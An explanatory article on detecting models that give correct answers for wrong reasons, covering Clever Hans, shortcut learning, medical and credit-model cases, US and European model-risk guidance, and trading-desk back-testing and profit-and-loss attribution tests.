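# How supervisors catch correct decisions made for wrong reasons before the results go wrong

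## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

A model is right for the wrong reason when it gives correct answers by relying on something that is only correlated with the right answer. For instance, a program that reads chest X-rays may learn to recognise the scanner of a hospital with many pneumonia patients and make little use of the lungs. It scores well until it is used on patients from elsewhere. The problem is hardest for people who must approve models they did not build, because developers usually show them a good test score first. Researchers often call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic.

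### The horse and the questioner

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. He appeared to add, read, name musical notes and know the calendar, even for strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen people, including a circus manager, a zoo director and two professors, met over two days to look for tricks. They divided up the parts of von Osten's body to watch for signals. They found none, and signed a statement ruling out both deliberate signals and involuntary ones of any familiar kind. One of them, Count zu Castell, had collected forty correct answers from Hans in eight days.

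The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then settled the matter with experiments he ran between 13 October and 29 November 1904. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of his 1907 German book, describes showing the horse cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that the horse's fatigue or mood could not explain the difference. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. Once the two men had told each other their numbers, he got 29 of 31.

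Hans was evidently getting something from the questioner, and Pfungst used blinders to test whether it was a visual cue. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when large blinders hid the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could see the questioner. An earlier test with small blinders had nearly given the opposite result. Hans kept straining to see around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those correctly. If one counts them as trials with the questioner hidden, as von Osten did, Hans scores about 53% on the hidden trials and seems to need no visual cue.

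The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose and could then get any answer he liked without asking a question.

The September group had mostly counted right answers. However many it collected, they could not show whether Hans was calculating or watching the questioner, because he would answer correctly either way when the questioner was visible and knew the solution. A trial in which the questioner doesn't know the solution is far more informative. Suppose Hans could read numerals with 98% reliability. He would then have a 2% chance of answering wrongly on such a trial, against 92% if he depended on the questioner, so a single wrong answer shifts the odds between the two explanations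 by a factor of 46. The group had tried five trials of roughly this sort, and Hans did badly. Carl Stumpf, a psychologist in the group, suggested in his notes that a misworded instruction might explain the result.

### Some terms

The *grounds* of a decision are what it actually depends on inside the model, which may differ from the explanation the model outputs or its maker gives. Hans's grounds were head movements. A *proxy* is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the available data but should not decide it. *Divergence* is the point at which the proxy stops matching the truth, so a model that relies on it starts to make mistakes. Pfungst forced a divergence. An *outcome test* compares a model's final outputs with what turned out to be true. The September group relied mainly on these tests. A *supervisor* is anyone charged with judging a model they did not build.

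Machine-learning papers usually call a proxy a shortcut, a spurious correlation or a Clever Hans effect. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) try to clarify these terms in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They call a correlation spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and they say a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Their running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds by their backgrounds. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how somebody collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature. A model that relies on the water is harder to catch because it will still be right most of the time, whereas one that relies on the signature will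 probably fail as soon as pictures arrive from another source.

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the model's task. If the task were to identify the habitat, the model should use the water. We therefore have to define a model's task before we can list its proxies.

Models easily learn to rely on proxies because training usually rewards correct outputs without specifying how to reach them. Steinmann and colleagues explain that a model tends to rely on a proxy when it is simpler to learn or less noisy than the relevant feature. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects examples from image recognition, including models that identified horses by a copyright mark on the photograph and aeroplanes by artefacts of the padding around the image.

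### Luck, proxies and false accounts

A correct answer can also be luck. Hans was fond of tapping three, and he was right when the answer happened to be three. Philosophers have long agreed that a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* recounts. A supervisor can easily catch luck with a large enough test of outcomes, because luck doesn't last. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions gets twenty in a row right about once in a million attempts.

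Decisions based on a proxy keep succeeding as long as the conditions hold. During that time, a larger outcome test of the same kind makes things worse, because it raises the supervisor's confidence without showing the reasons behind the decisions.

Giving a false explanation for a right answer is a separate fault from reaching it on bad grounds, and it can happen even when the grounds are good. Von Osten, for example, sincerely believed that Hans answered correctly by hearing him silently pronounce the question, and his experiments seemed to support this. When he blocked the supposed sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he left its path open, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated both procedures and got correct answers even when the sound was supposedly blocked, and even when he didn't pronounce the question inwardly at all. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

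A language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before an answer, may not reflect what produced the answer. The steps may also be flawed. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from three small language models and found flawed reasoning in 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. These percentages measure only the quality of the written steps. A flawed step might have led to the correct answer by accident or had no effect on it.

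### How accuracy picks the wrong model

A test might have 1,000 cases that each call for a yes or a no, and a proxy that agrees with the truth in 970 of them. One model bases its answers on the proxy and reads it perfectly. Another bases its answers on the real cause, which is hard to measure, so this model errs in 5% of cases, spread evenly across the test.

| Cases | Right answers, model reading the proxy | Right answers, model reading the real cause |
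|---|---|---|
| 970 where proxy and truth agree | 970 | about 921 |
| 30 where proxy and truth differ | 0 | about 29 |
| All 1,000 | 970 (97%) | 950 (95%) |
| Another 1,000, where the proxy agrees only 60% of the time | 600 (60%) | 950 (95%) |

Anyone choosing by accuracy on the original 1,000 will pick the model that uses the proxy. If that model is then used where the proxy agrees with the truth only 60% of the time, its accuracy falls to 60%, while the other model's stays at 95% if the cause still works as before. The model that uses the proxy is more accurate as long as the proxy agrees with the truth more than 95% of the time.

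Only the 30 cases where proxy and truth differ show which one a model relies on. In the other 970, either model would be expected to answer correctly, and a wrong answer could come from a noisy reading of either feature. The 30 cases are decisive if somebody looks at them separately, because a model that relies on the proxy gets none right and one that relies on the truth gets about 29. If they are counted only in the total, the error rate looks impressively low. But the supervisor can separate them only after thinking of the proxy.

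Cases where the proxy and the truth differ may also be too rare to appear in a sample. If they make up 1 case in 1,000, a random sample of *n* cases has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995. One such case is weak evidence, because even the model that uses the real cause gets 1 in 20 of them wrong. A 95% chance of including at least five requires a sample of roughly 9,150 cases.

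This arithmetic assumes that the sample comes from a population in which proxy and truth sometimes differ, but often it doesn't. Developers commonly split one dataset at random into a part for training and a part for testing. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) points out that both parts then carry the same biases, so the test hides the reliance on proxies. If every scan came from one hospital, no sample of them is large enough to reveal this reliance. Cross-validation, which repeats the split many times and averages the scores, has the same weakness. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports the problem in models that learn without labelled answers, such as those that judge how similar two images are or flag anomalies. Their flawed strategies passed cross-validation and could surface much later as errors in systems built on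 them.

### Is a good proxy good enough?

One can reasonably ask why the reason behind a decision matters if the proxy predicts well. A forecaster who is right 97% of the time is more useful than one who is right 95% of the time, and most people rely on a barometer without asking why its readings predict the weather.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained some models only on features that plausibly cause the outcome and others on all available features, then tested both on a population not used in training. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking counted as causes, while high blood pressure counted as a consequence. The models trained on all features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, on both the original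 population and the new one, and their accuracy dropped no more between the two than that of the causal models.

The causal models lost partly because they had so few features to work with. For hospital mortality, only 5 of 7,491 features qualified as clear causes. But a looser selection of 1,445 features also lost, so that can't be the whole explanation. In theory, causal models give the best result under the worst possible change, and Nastl and Hardt found in simulated data that causal features came out ahead only when the shift was strong. The changes in their real datasets were apparently milder. The "good enough" view is therefore often correct for forecasting in a population that differs moderately from the old one.

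A prediction based on a proxy stays accurate only while the link between proxy and truth lasts, and while acting on the prediction does not break that link. The second condition is easy to overlook. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.) Then a third system, which produced readable rules, generated one stating that asthma *lowers* the risk of death.

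Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the care worked well. A hospital that sent them home as low-risk would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, worried about what else the networks had learned, and chose logistic regression instead. Checking predictions against outcomes in the old records could not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care.

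Caruana (2022) later observed that a pneumonia model of this kind suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer that only forecasts costs doesn't change patients' care, so the model's reliance on asthma is sound for that purpose. Asthma becomes a dangerous proxy when a doctor uses the model to decide what care to give.

If the hospital had acted on the asthma rule, deaths would eventually have exposed the mistake, but sometimes the results never expose it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and now wants to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its model predicts survival from tumour growth, so patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment,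 even though those tumours respond better to it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour and, with treatment, 70% of the slow group and 50% of the fast group survive six months. Without treatment, only 30% of the fast group survive, so under the new policy 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen across a whole class of such models, and conclude that good accuracy after deployment sometimes signals benefit and sometimes harm. A supervisor who relies on a drop in accuracy to reveal the harm may therefore never see one.

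### Who has to judge

Bank model validators assess models of credit losses, fraud or market risk built by another team or an outside vendor. They can usually read the documentation, examine the development data and rerun the model, though vendors tend to disclose less. They normally decide whether a model is acceptable before the bank starts using it and review it again at intervals, and government examiners may check their work. Since loans can take years to go bad, validators often have to decide before they can properly test the model against outcomes. This is one reason bank guidance also covers conceptual soundness, which means having a good justification for a model's design, assumptions and data choices.

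A medical device reviewer works for a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The reviewer judges a product mainly from the manufacturer's description of it and the results of the manufacturer's own studies, but can ask for more. Reviewers can't normally experiment with the model itself, and they decide before the product goes on sale, usually against a deadline. Their judgment therefore depends heavily on whether the manufacturer did external validation, which means testing the model on data from places or times not used to build it.

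Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a neural network to work out what its outputs depend on. With access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, they can run any input, change the model's internal values and record what happens at every step. Few validators or device reviewers have that much access. Most interpretability research also isn't tied to an approval decision, so researchers can keep working until their explanation holds up. An auditor who uses the same techniques on a model before its release has to meet a deadline someone else sets.

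## Reviewing a model's design before its results

A bank's validators can review a lending model's design before any new loan has had time to default. They can examine what the model predicts, which inputs it uses, and whether each input moves the prediction in a direction that makes sense to someone who knows lending. US regulators call this a review of conceptual soundness. It can expose a proxy, but only if the reviewer understands the inputs.

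### The American guidance

The practice took its present form from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued with a letter known as SR 11-7. The guidance divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the same three parts.

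In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC expected developers to document evidence for their theory, assumptions, data and calculations. They expected validators to assess that evidence, run further tests where necessary and compare the model with alternatives. Developers also had to identify and justify any "data proxies", meaning measurements they knowingly substituted for something they couldn't measure. Developers can't identify proxies they don't know the model is using, so validators have to look for those themselves.

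Under SR 26-2, validators still assess a model's design, assumptions and data, but the agencies now consider a review of the theory important only for some models. For the rest, they accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. The change addresses the problem that an AI model's logic may not be transparent, which the OCC had already acknowledged in its 2021 booklet for examiners, *Model Risk Management*. Even so, the OCC wanted banks to understand thoroughly how a model used for credit decisions reaches its conclusions.

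Both versions rely on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults and have enough influence to get them fixed.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Validators examine the theory, assumptions, data and variables, and compare alternatives | Validators examine design, assumptions and data, but can use other assessments where reviewing the theory is less practical |
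| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Independence | Validators generally don't build or use the model and have no stake in its approval | Challengers need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| Frequency | At least one review a year | Depends on the model |
| Force | Refers to "supervisory expectations" | Sets no enforceable standards |

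The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its departments. They had already written in 2011 that independence wasn't an end in itself. Their position is defensible, since a separate department can still approve models without proper scrutiny. But independence still helps, because the person who chose an input has usually found a reason for it already and is badly placed to notice that the reason is wrong.

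The 2011 guidance was never formally binding either. According to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 guidance's references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure how examiners would treat departures from it. The agencies now state that they will not criticize banks for non-compliance, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. Neither version of the guidance reports how often these reviews catch flawed models. The evidence for the reviews is mostly individual cases, and published cases tend to be ones where somebody found the flaw.

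### A default model under review

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on personal loans. Its developers propose a logistic regression, which estimates an applicant's probability of default *p* from inputs *x₁* to *xₖ*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b₀* + *b₁x₁* + … + *bₖxₖ*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of default. Each coefficient *b* is how much the log-odds change when its input rises by one and the other inputs stay the same, so a positive coefficient means that predicted risk rises with the input. The figures in this example are invented.

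The validator starts with the model's purpose, because the purpose determines which records are relevant. The bank will use this model to decide who gets a loan, but it has repayment records only for people it has already lent to. If it now plans to accept applicants it used to refuse, those records are little help in predicting whether those applicants will repay.

The next thing to review is the target. The developers have defined default as falling 90 days behind within two years. They could have predicted the money lost instead, but then a borrower who will almost certainly default on a tiny loan would look safer than one with a small chance of defaulting on a large loan. The amount lost might be a suitable target for forecasting the bank's losses, but it would be a poor guide to whether an applicant can repay.

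For every input, the validator asks why it should affect repayment and whether the bank will know it when the customer applies. The number of calls from the collections department would predict default very well, but those calls begin only after a borrower is in trouble. A branch code also needs close scrutiny, because a lending model could rely on it the way an X-ray model relies on signs of which hospital's scanner took the image.

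The validator also writes down the expected direction of each effect, preferably before seeing the coefficients, because people can easily think of a reason for almost any sign once they have seen it.

| Input | Expected effect on risk | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income, per 10 points | Higher | +0.31 |
| Share of credit limit in use, per 10 points | Higher | +0.12 |
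| Years in current job | Lower | −0.06 |
| Missed a payment in the past two years | Higher | **−0.25** |

The last coefficient has the wrong sign. Since e^−0.25 is about 0.78, a recent missed payment cuts the model's predicted odds of default by 22%.

A coding error is the easiest explanation to check. Somebody may have swapped the codes for yes and no, or entered missing records as zeros. If the coding is right, the validator checks whether the result could be chance. With 100,000 loans in the data, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.06. The 95% interval, roughly −0.36 to −0.14, excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

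The validator then finds that loan officers asked most applicants with a missed payment for a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't. The model has no input for guarantors. Assuming that the other inputs are similar across the groups, splitting the records by whether the borrower had a guarantor gives the following default rates.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
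| No guarantor | 4,000 of 80,000 (5%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Guarantor | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |
| All loans | 4,100 of 90,000 (4.6%) | 360 of 10,000 (3.6%) |

A missed payment doubles the default rate both with and without a guarantor. It seems to lower the rate when the two groups are combined only because 80% of the borrowers who had missed a payment had guarantors, against 11% of the others. If the bank used this model to lend to 1,000 applicants with a missed payment and no guarantor, it would expect about 36 defaults and get about 100. Testing the model on the old loans would not reveal this error unless somebody split the results by guarantor, because the model correctly predicts the 3.6% default rate for all borrowers with a missed payment.

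The best repair is to add the guarantor as an input and fit the model again. The coefficient for a missed payment then becomes about +0.74, which roughly doubles the odds. If the bank never recorded guarantors, the options are worse. Deleting the missed-payment input may shift some of the false reassurance to related inputs, such as heavy use of a credit limit. Forcing the coefficient to be positive makes the model look right, but the data don't show how large the coefficient should be. The validator can also bar the model from deciding on applicants with a recent missed payment. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to withhold a model with significant deficiencies, or restrict its use very tightly, until they had fixed the deficiencies.

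An unexpected sign is sometimes correct and the validator's expectation wrong, so the validator should investigate the sign first and base any repair on the findings.

### Challenger models and overrides

The developers should also explain which alternatives they rejected. A validator can test their choice with a challenger model, a second model for the same task that uses a different method or different data. The OCC describes analysing differences in the two models' performance and then monitoring both. If the model in use does worse and nobody can explain the gap, the bank can use the challenger to adjust that model or to replace it temporarily.

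To find a proxy, the validator should look at the applicants for whom the two models' predictions differ most. A challenger with guarantor data would give different predictions from the default model for people who had missed payments. A challenger with the same four inputs would probably make the same mistake as the default model, however sophisticated its method, so their predictions would match. This is a good reason to heed the Federal Reserve and OCC's warning that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort.

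Once a model is in use, supervisors can also learn from staff overrides, such as when a loan officer refuses someone the model would accept. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. If officers refuse 300 applicants whom the default model approved, and in 240 cases write "missed payment, no guarantor", supervisors can identify the missing input from those notes before anyone defaults.

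The results of overrides are harder to interpret. The bank eventually learns whether an officer was wrong to lend to someone the model would refuse, but it never learns whether an officer was wrong to refuse someone the model would accept. Officers can also be careless or prejudiced, and the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists excessive overrides among the misuses that examiners had found. The FDIC (2024) still told its examiners to expect bank management to review how overrides perform, but the monitoring section of SR 26-2 doesn't mention them. The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin and its 2021 booklet when it adopted the new guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

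### The asthma term

The pneumonia project of the 1990s had much the same problem as the bank in the example, with intensive care playing the role of the guarantor. The researchers chose logistic regression because it was readable. Their logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets to see whether a readable model could match the accuracy of less readable ones. It held 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with 46 features for each. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Their model gives every feature its own curve, and adds a few terms for pairs of features:

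ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β₀* + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

For any patient, a reader can look up the height of each curve and add the heights to get the predicted risk. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The finished model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs, few enough for someone to inspect all 56. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees.

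The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the 1990s project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but left that for further investigation. The heart-rate curve looked odd because the recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none. Apparently hospital staff had entered zero for any rate they considered normal.

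As in the 1990s, a test on the old records could not have revealed the asthma problem. The reviewers found it because they noticed a relationship that contradicted medical knowledge and knew enough about hospital care to explain it.

They could repair the model by removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates a tool for such edits. It removes the term and describes the removal as conservative, because asthma may truly increase the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes adding the missing treatment information and retraining the model, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. This resembles adding the guarantor, but a hospital wants the prediction before it decides on treatment. Someone would have to enter a hypothetical level of care, such as treatment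 at home, and the records may contain few asthma patients treated that way.

### Cost as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a flaw in a commercial algorithm that checking signs would not have caught, because the flaw was in what the algorithm was built to predict. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

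The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on health and then on cost. If a score means the same thing for both groups, Black and white patients who share it should be about equally ill on average.

Patients whom the algorithm scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Yet *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* recounts that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Across the whole sample, they had 58% more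 active chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took the findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

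A design reviewer could have raised the problem before seeing any results, by noticing that the algorithm was meant to find the patients who needed the most help but was designed to predict spending. Showing that this mismatch did harm required an outcome test that used illness as the outcome. Testing the predictions against the costs of a million more patients would only have made the algorithm look better.

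### What other regulators require

The Bank of England insists more firmly on independent validation than US regulators now do. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It calls for independent validation that effectively challenges both the development and the use of models, and for a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk. Banks can also rate a model as more complex because it is hard to interpret, which may lead to a tougher review.

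The European Central Bank added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025. The guide covers models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, and a bank needs supervisory permission to use one. The ECB expects the bank to explain a machine-learning model adequately and show that its performance justifies its complexity. EU capital law separately requires the inputs to be a reasonable and effective basis for the predictions. A US validator who can't review a model's theory may use another kind of assessment, but a European bank also has to justify the model's complexity.

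Medical device regulators have a narrower requirement. In guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted in 2017, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum asks makers of medical software to show a "valid clinical association", meaning a well-founded connection between the software's output and the medical condition it is for. A maker can cite published research and professional guidelines, or carry out a new study. The Forum also asks for evidence that the software processes its inputs correctly and that its output achieves the intended purpose in patients.

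This requirement would have led reviewers to question the cost algorithm, because predicted spending is only loosely connected to need. It would do little to catch an X-ray model that diagnoses pneumonia by recognising the scanner, because the diagnosis has a valid association with the disease and the fault is in how the model reaches it.

### Where design review fails

Checking the signs of a model's coefficients won't alert a validator to a proxy whose effect has the expected sign. Suppose the default model had an input for recent credit applications, which lenders expect to raise the risk. Its coefficient is positive, but this could be mainly because one broker sends every customer to five lenders and happens to attract customers who are likely to default. If the broker improves its screening, the input will stop predicting default.

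The work also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Caruana and colleagues applied their method to a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model, trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features, had 4,456 terms. It was as accurate as the best of the less readable methods, with an AUROC of 0.783. But they examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients, and wrote that experts cannot carefully examine every term when there are so many.

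At five minutes a term, someone could read the pneumonia model in under five hours, but the readmission model would take about nine working weeks. Sorting the terms by importance helps, because a few usually have most of the influence on the predictions, but a term that matters little on average can still be dangerous for a small group of patients. Reviewing every possible pair of features would take far longer, since the 46 pneumonia features can form 1,035 pairs and the 3,956 readmission features can form about 7.8 million.

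With more time or staff, a bank or hospital could review a long list of inputs, but only if each input means something on its own. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives a model a million numbers, and no doctor can say whether a brighter pixel in row 412 should raise the risk of pneumonia. A reviewer can still question the target and ask which hospitals supplied the images. But the scanner used for each image won't appear on the list of inputs, because the model infers it from combinations of pixels. Benchmarking, one of the alternatives that SR 26-2 allows, may not expose the model's reliance on the scanner either, since a second model trained on the same hospitals' images can learn to recognise the same scanner.

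## Scoring the intermediate steps as well as the final answer

A supervisor who can't judge a model's inputs may still be able to check its intermediate steps. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Striking out both threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but there it is wrong. A teacher who marks only the answers won't notice the faulty method until the pupil meets a fraction like 13/34, but one who reads the working can object straight away. Bank supervisors, medical researchers and language-model developers all use versions of this check. It requires steps that someone can score separately from the final answer, and a way of knowing what each step should have been.

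### Back-testing a trading model

A bank that trades securities must hold capital against possible trading losses, and some banks calculate the amount with their own models. These models often produce a value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that the bank will exceed on only a small share of days. If the model is right, a bank with a one-day 99% VaR of €10 million will lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

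Back-testing compares these forecasts with the bank's later profits and losses. The rules are in *Internal models approach*, chapter MAR32 of the Basel Committee's international bank standards. The bank counts its exceptions, meaning days when it lost more than the VaR, over the latest 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where it has to hold more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor raises the requirement automatically and may forbid the model.

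These limits allow for bad luck, since even an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year. They also let some poor models through. A bank whose losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The limits for a single trading desk are looser. A desk can't use the model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%.

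Back-testing is an outcome test that reduces each day to a yes or a no. It can show that a model predicts big losses about as often as they occur, but not whether the model includes what causes them.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

MAR32 adds a second test for each desk, which compares two series of daily profits to detect simplifications in the risk model that are large enough to matter. One such simplification is leaving out a risk factor, meaning a price or rate that affects the value of the desk's positions.

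The hypothetical profit and loss (HPL) is what the desk would have made or lost if it had not traded that day. The bank calculates it by revaluing the previous day's closing positions at the current day's market prices, using the same pricing models as for its reported profits. The risk-theoretical profit and loss (RTPL) is what the risk model's valuation engine calculates for the day, using only the risk factors in that model. If the risk model includes everything important, the two figures should be close on most days.

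The bank first checks whether good and bad days coincide. It ranks the 250 days from worst to best by HPL, ranks them again by RTPL, and calculates the Spearman correlation of the two sets of ranks:

*r* = cov(*R*_HPL, *R*_RTPL) / (*σ*(*R*_HPL) × *σ*(*R*_RTPL))

Here *R* is a day's rank, cov is the covariance and *σ* is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

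The bank then checks whether the two series contain gains and losses of similar sizes, whatever days they fell on. For any amount *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of days with a profit of *x* or less. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the widest gap between the two shares:

KS = max |*F*_RTPL(*x*) − *F*_HPL(*x*)|

Each check can detect errors that the other misses. If a risk model always gave half the true gain or loss, it would rank the days perfectly, so its Spearman correlation would be 1. But if profits followed a bell curve, its KS statistic would be about 0.16, which is too high to pass.

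| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | Can use the model |
| Amber | Any other result | Any other result | Can use the model, but with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 | Must use the regulators' standardised approach |

A desk is rated green only if its results on both metrics are green, and one red result puts it in the red zone. To return to green, it must have green results on both metrics and have met the back-testing limits over the previous 12 months.

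### The wrong risk factor with the right volatility

Suppose a desk holds shares in regional banks, and its daily profit has a standard deviation of €1 million. The risk model has no prices for these shares, so its developers have used a broad stock index instead, scaled to have the same standard deviation. The correlation between the index and the desk's shares is 0.5. These figures are invented, and the calculations assume that profits are normally distributed.

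The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or €2.33 million. Since the volatility is right, the desk loses more than that on about 1% of days. The two profit distributions also match, apart from sampling noise, because both are bell curves of the same width. Typical results for a year might be:

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions at 99% | 2 or 3 | Pass |
| KS statistic | 0.06 | Green |
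| Spearman correlation | 0.48 | Red |

Only the correlation reveals the problem. The index rises on many days when the bank shares fall, but those days don't affect the number of exceptions or the overall spread of profits.

The index is a proxy for the desk's shares, and it becomes inaccurate when something affects only regional banks. If those banks' share prices swung twice as much while the index stayed calm, the desk would lose more than its VaR on about 12% of days. Back-testing would reveal the model's error, but only after a run of losses. Hedging based on the model could also leave the desk exposed. If the desk sold enough of the index to offset its shares, the model's estimate of its risk would be nearly zero, but its actual profits would still have a standard deviation of €1 million, because the hedge would add as much variation as it removed.

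The attribution test can miss errors too. HPL comes from the bank's own pricing models, so if the risk model shares a mistake with them, the two series will agree. The green zone is also fairly wide. If profits are normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variance in HPL unexplained by RTPL.

### Do hedged desks fail unfairly?

An earlier version of the test used ratios based on the unexplained part of the profit. Banks objected that it failed desks for being well hedged, and KPMG (2018) described very high failure rates and systematic failure of hedged portfolios.

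A simple example supports the objection that hedging can make a desk fail the test. Suppose a risk model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of €0.1 million a day. If the desk's daily profits have a standard deviation of €1 million, the ordinary correlation between HPL and RTPL is 0.995. If a good hedge cuts the standard deviation of profits to €0.1 million and leaves the errors unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.71 and the Spearman correlation to about 0.69, which is just inside the red zone. The desk then loses the use of its model even though the hedge has made it safer.

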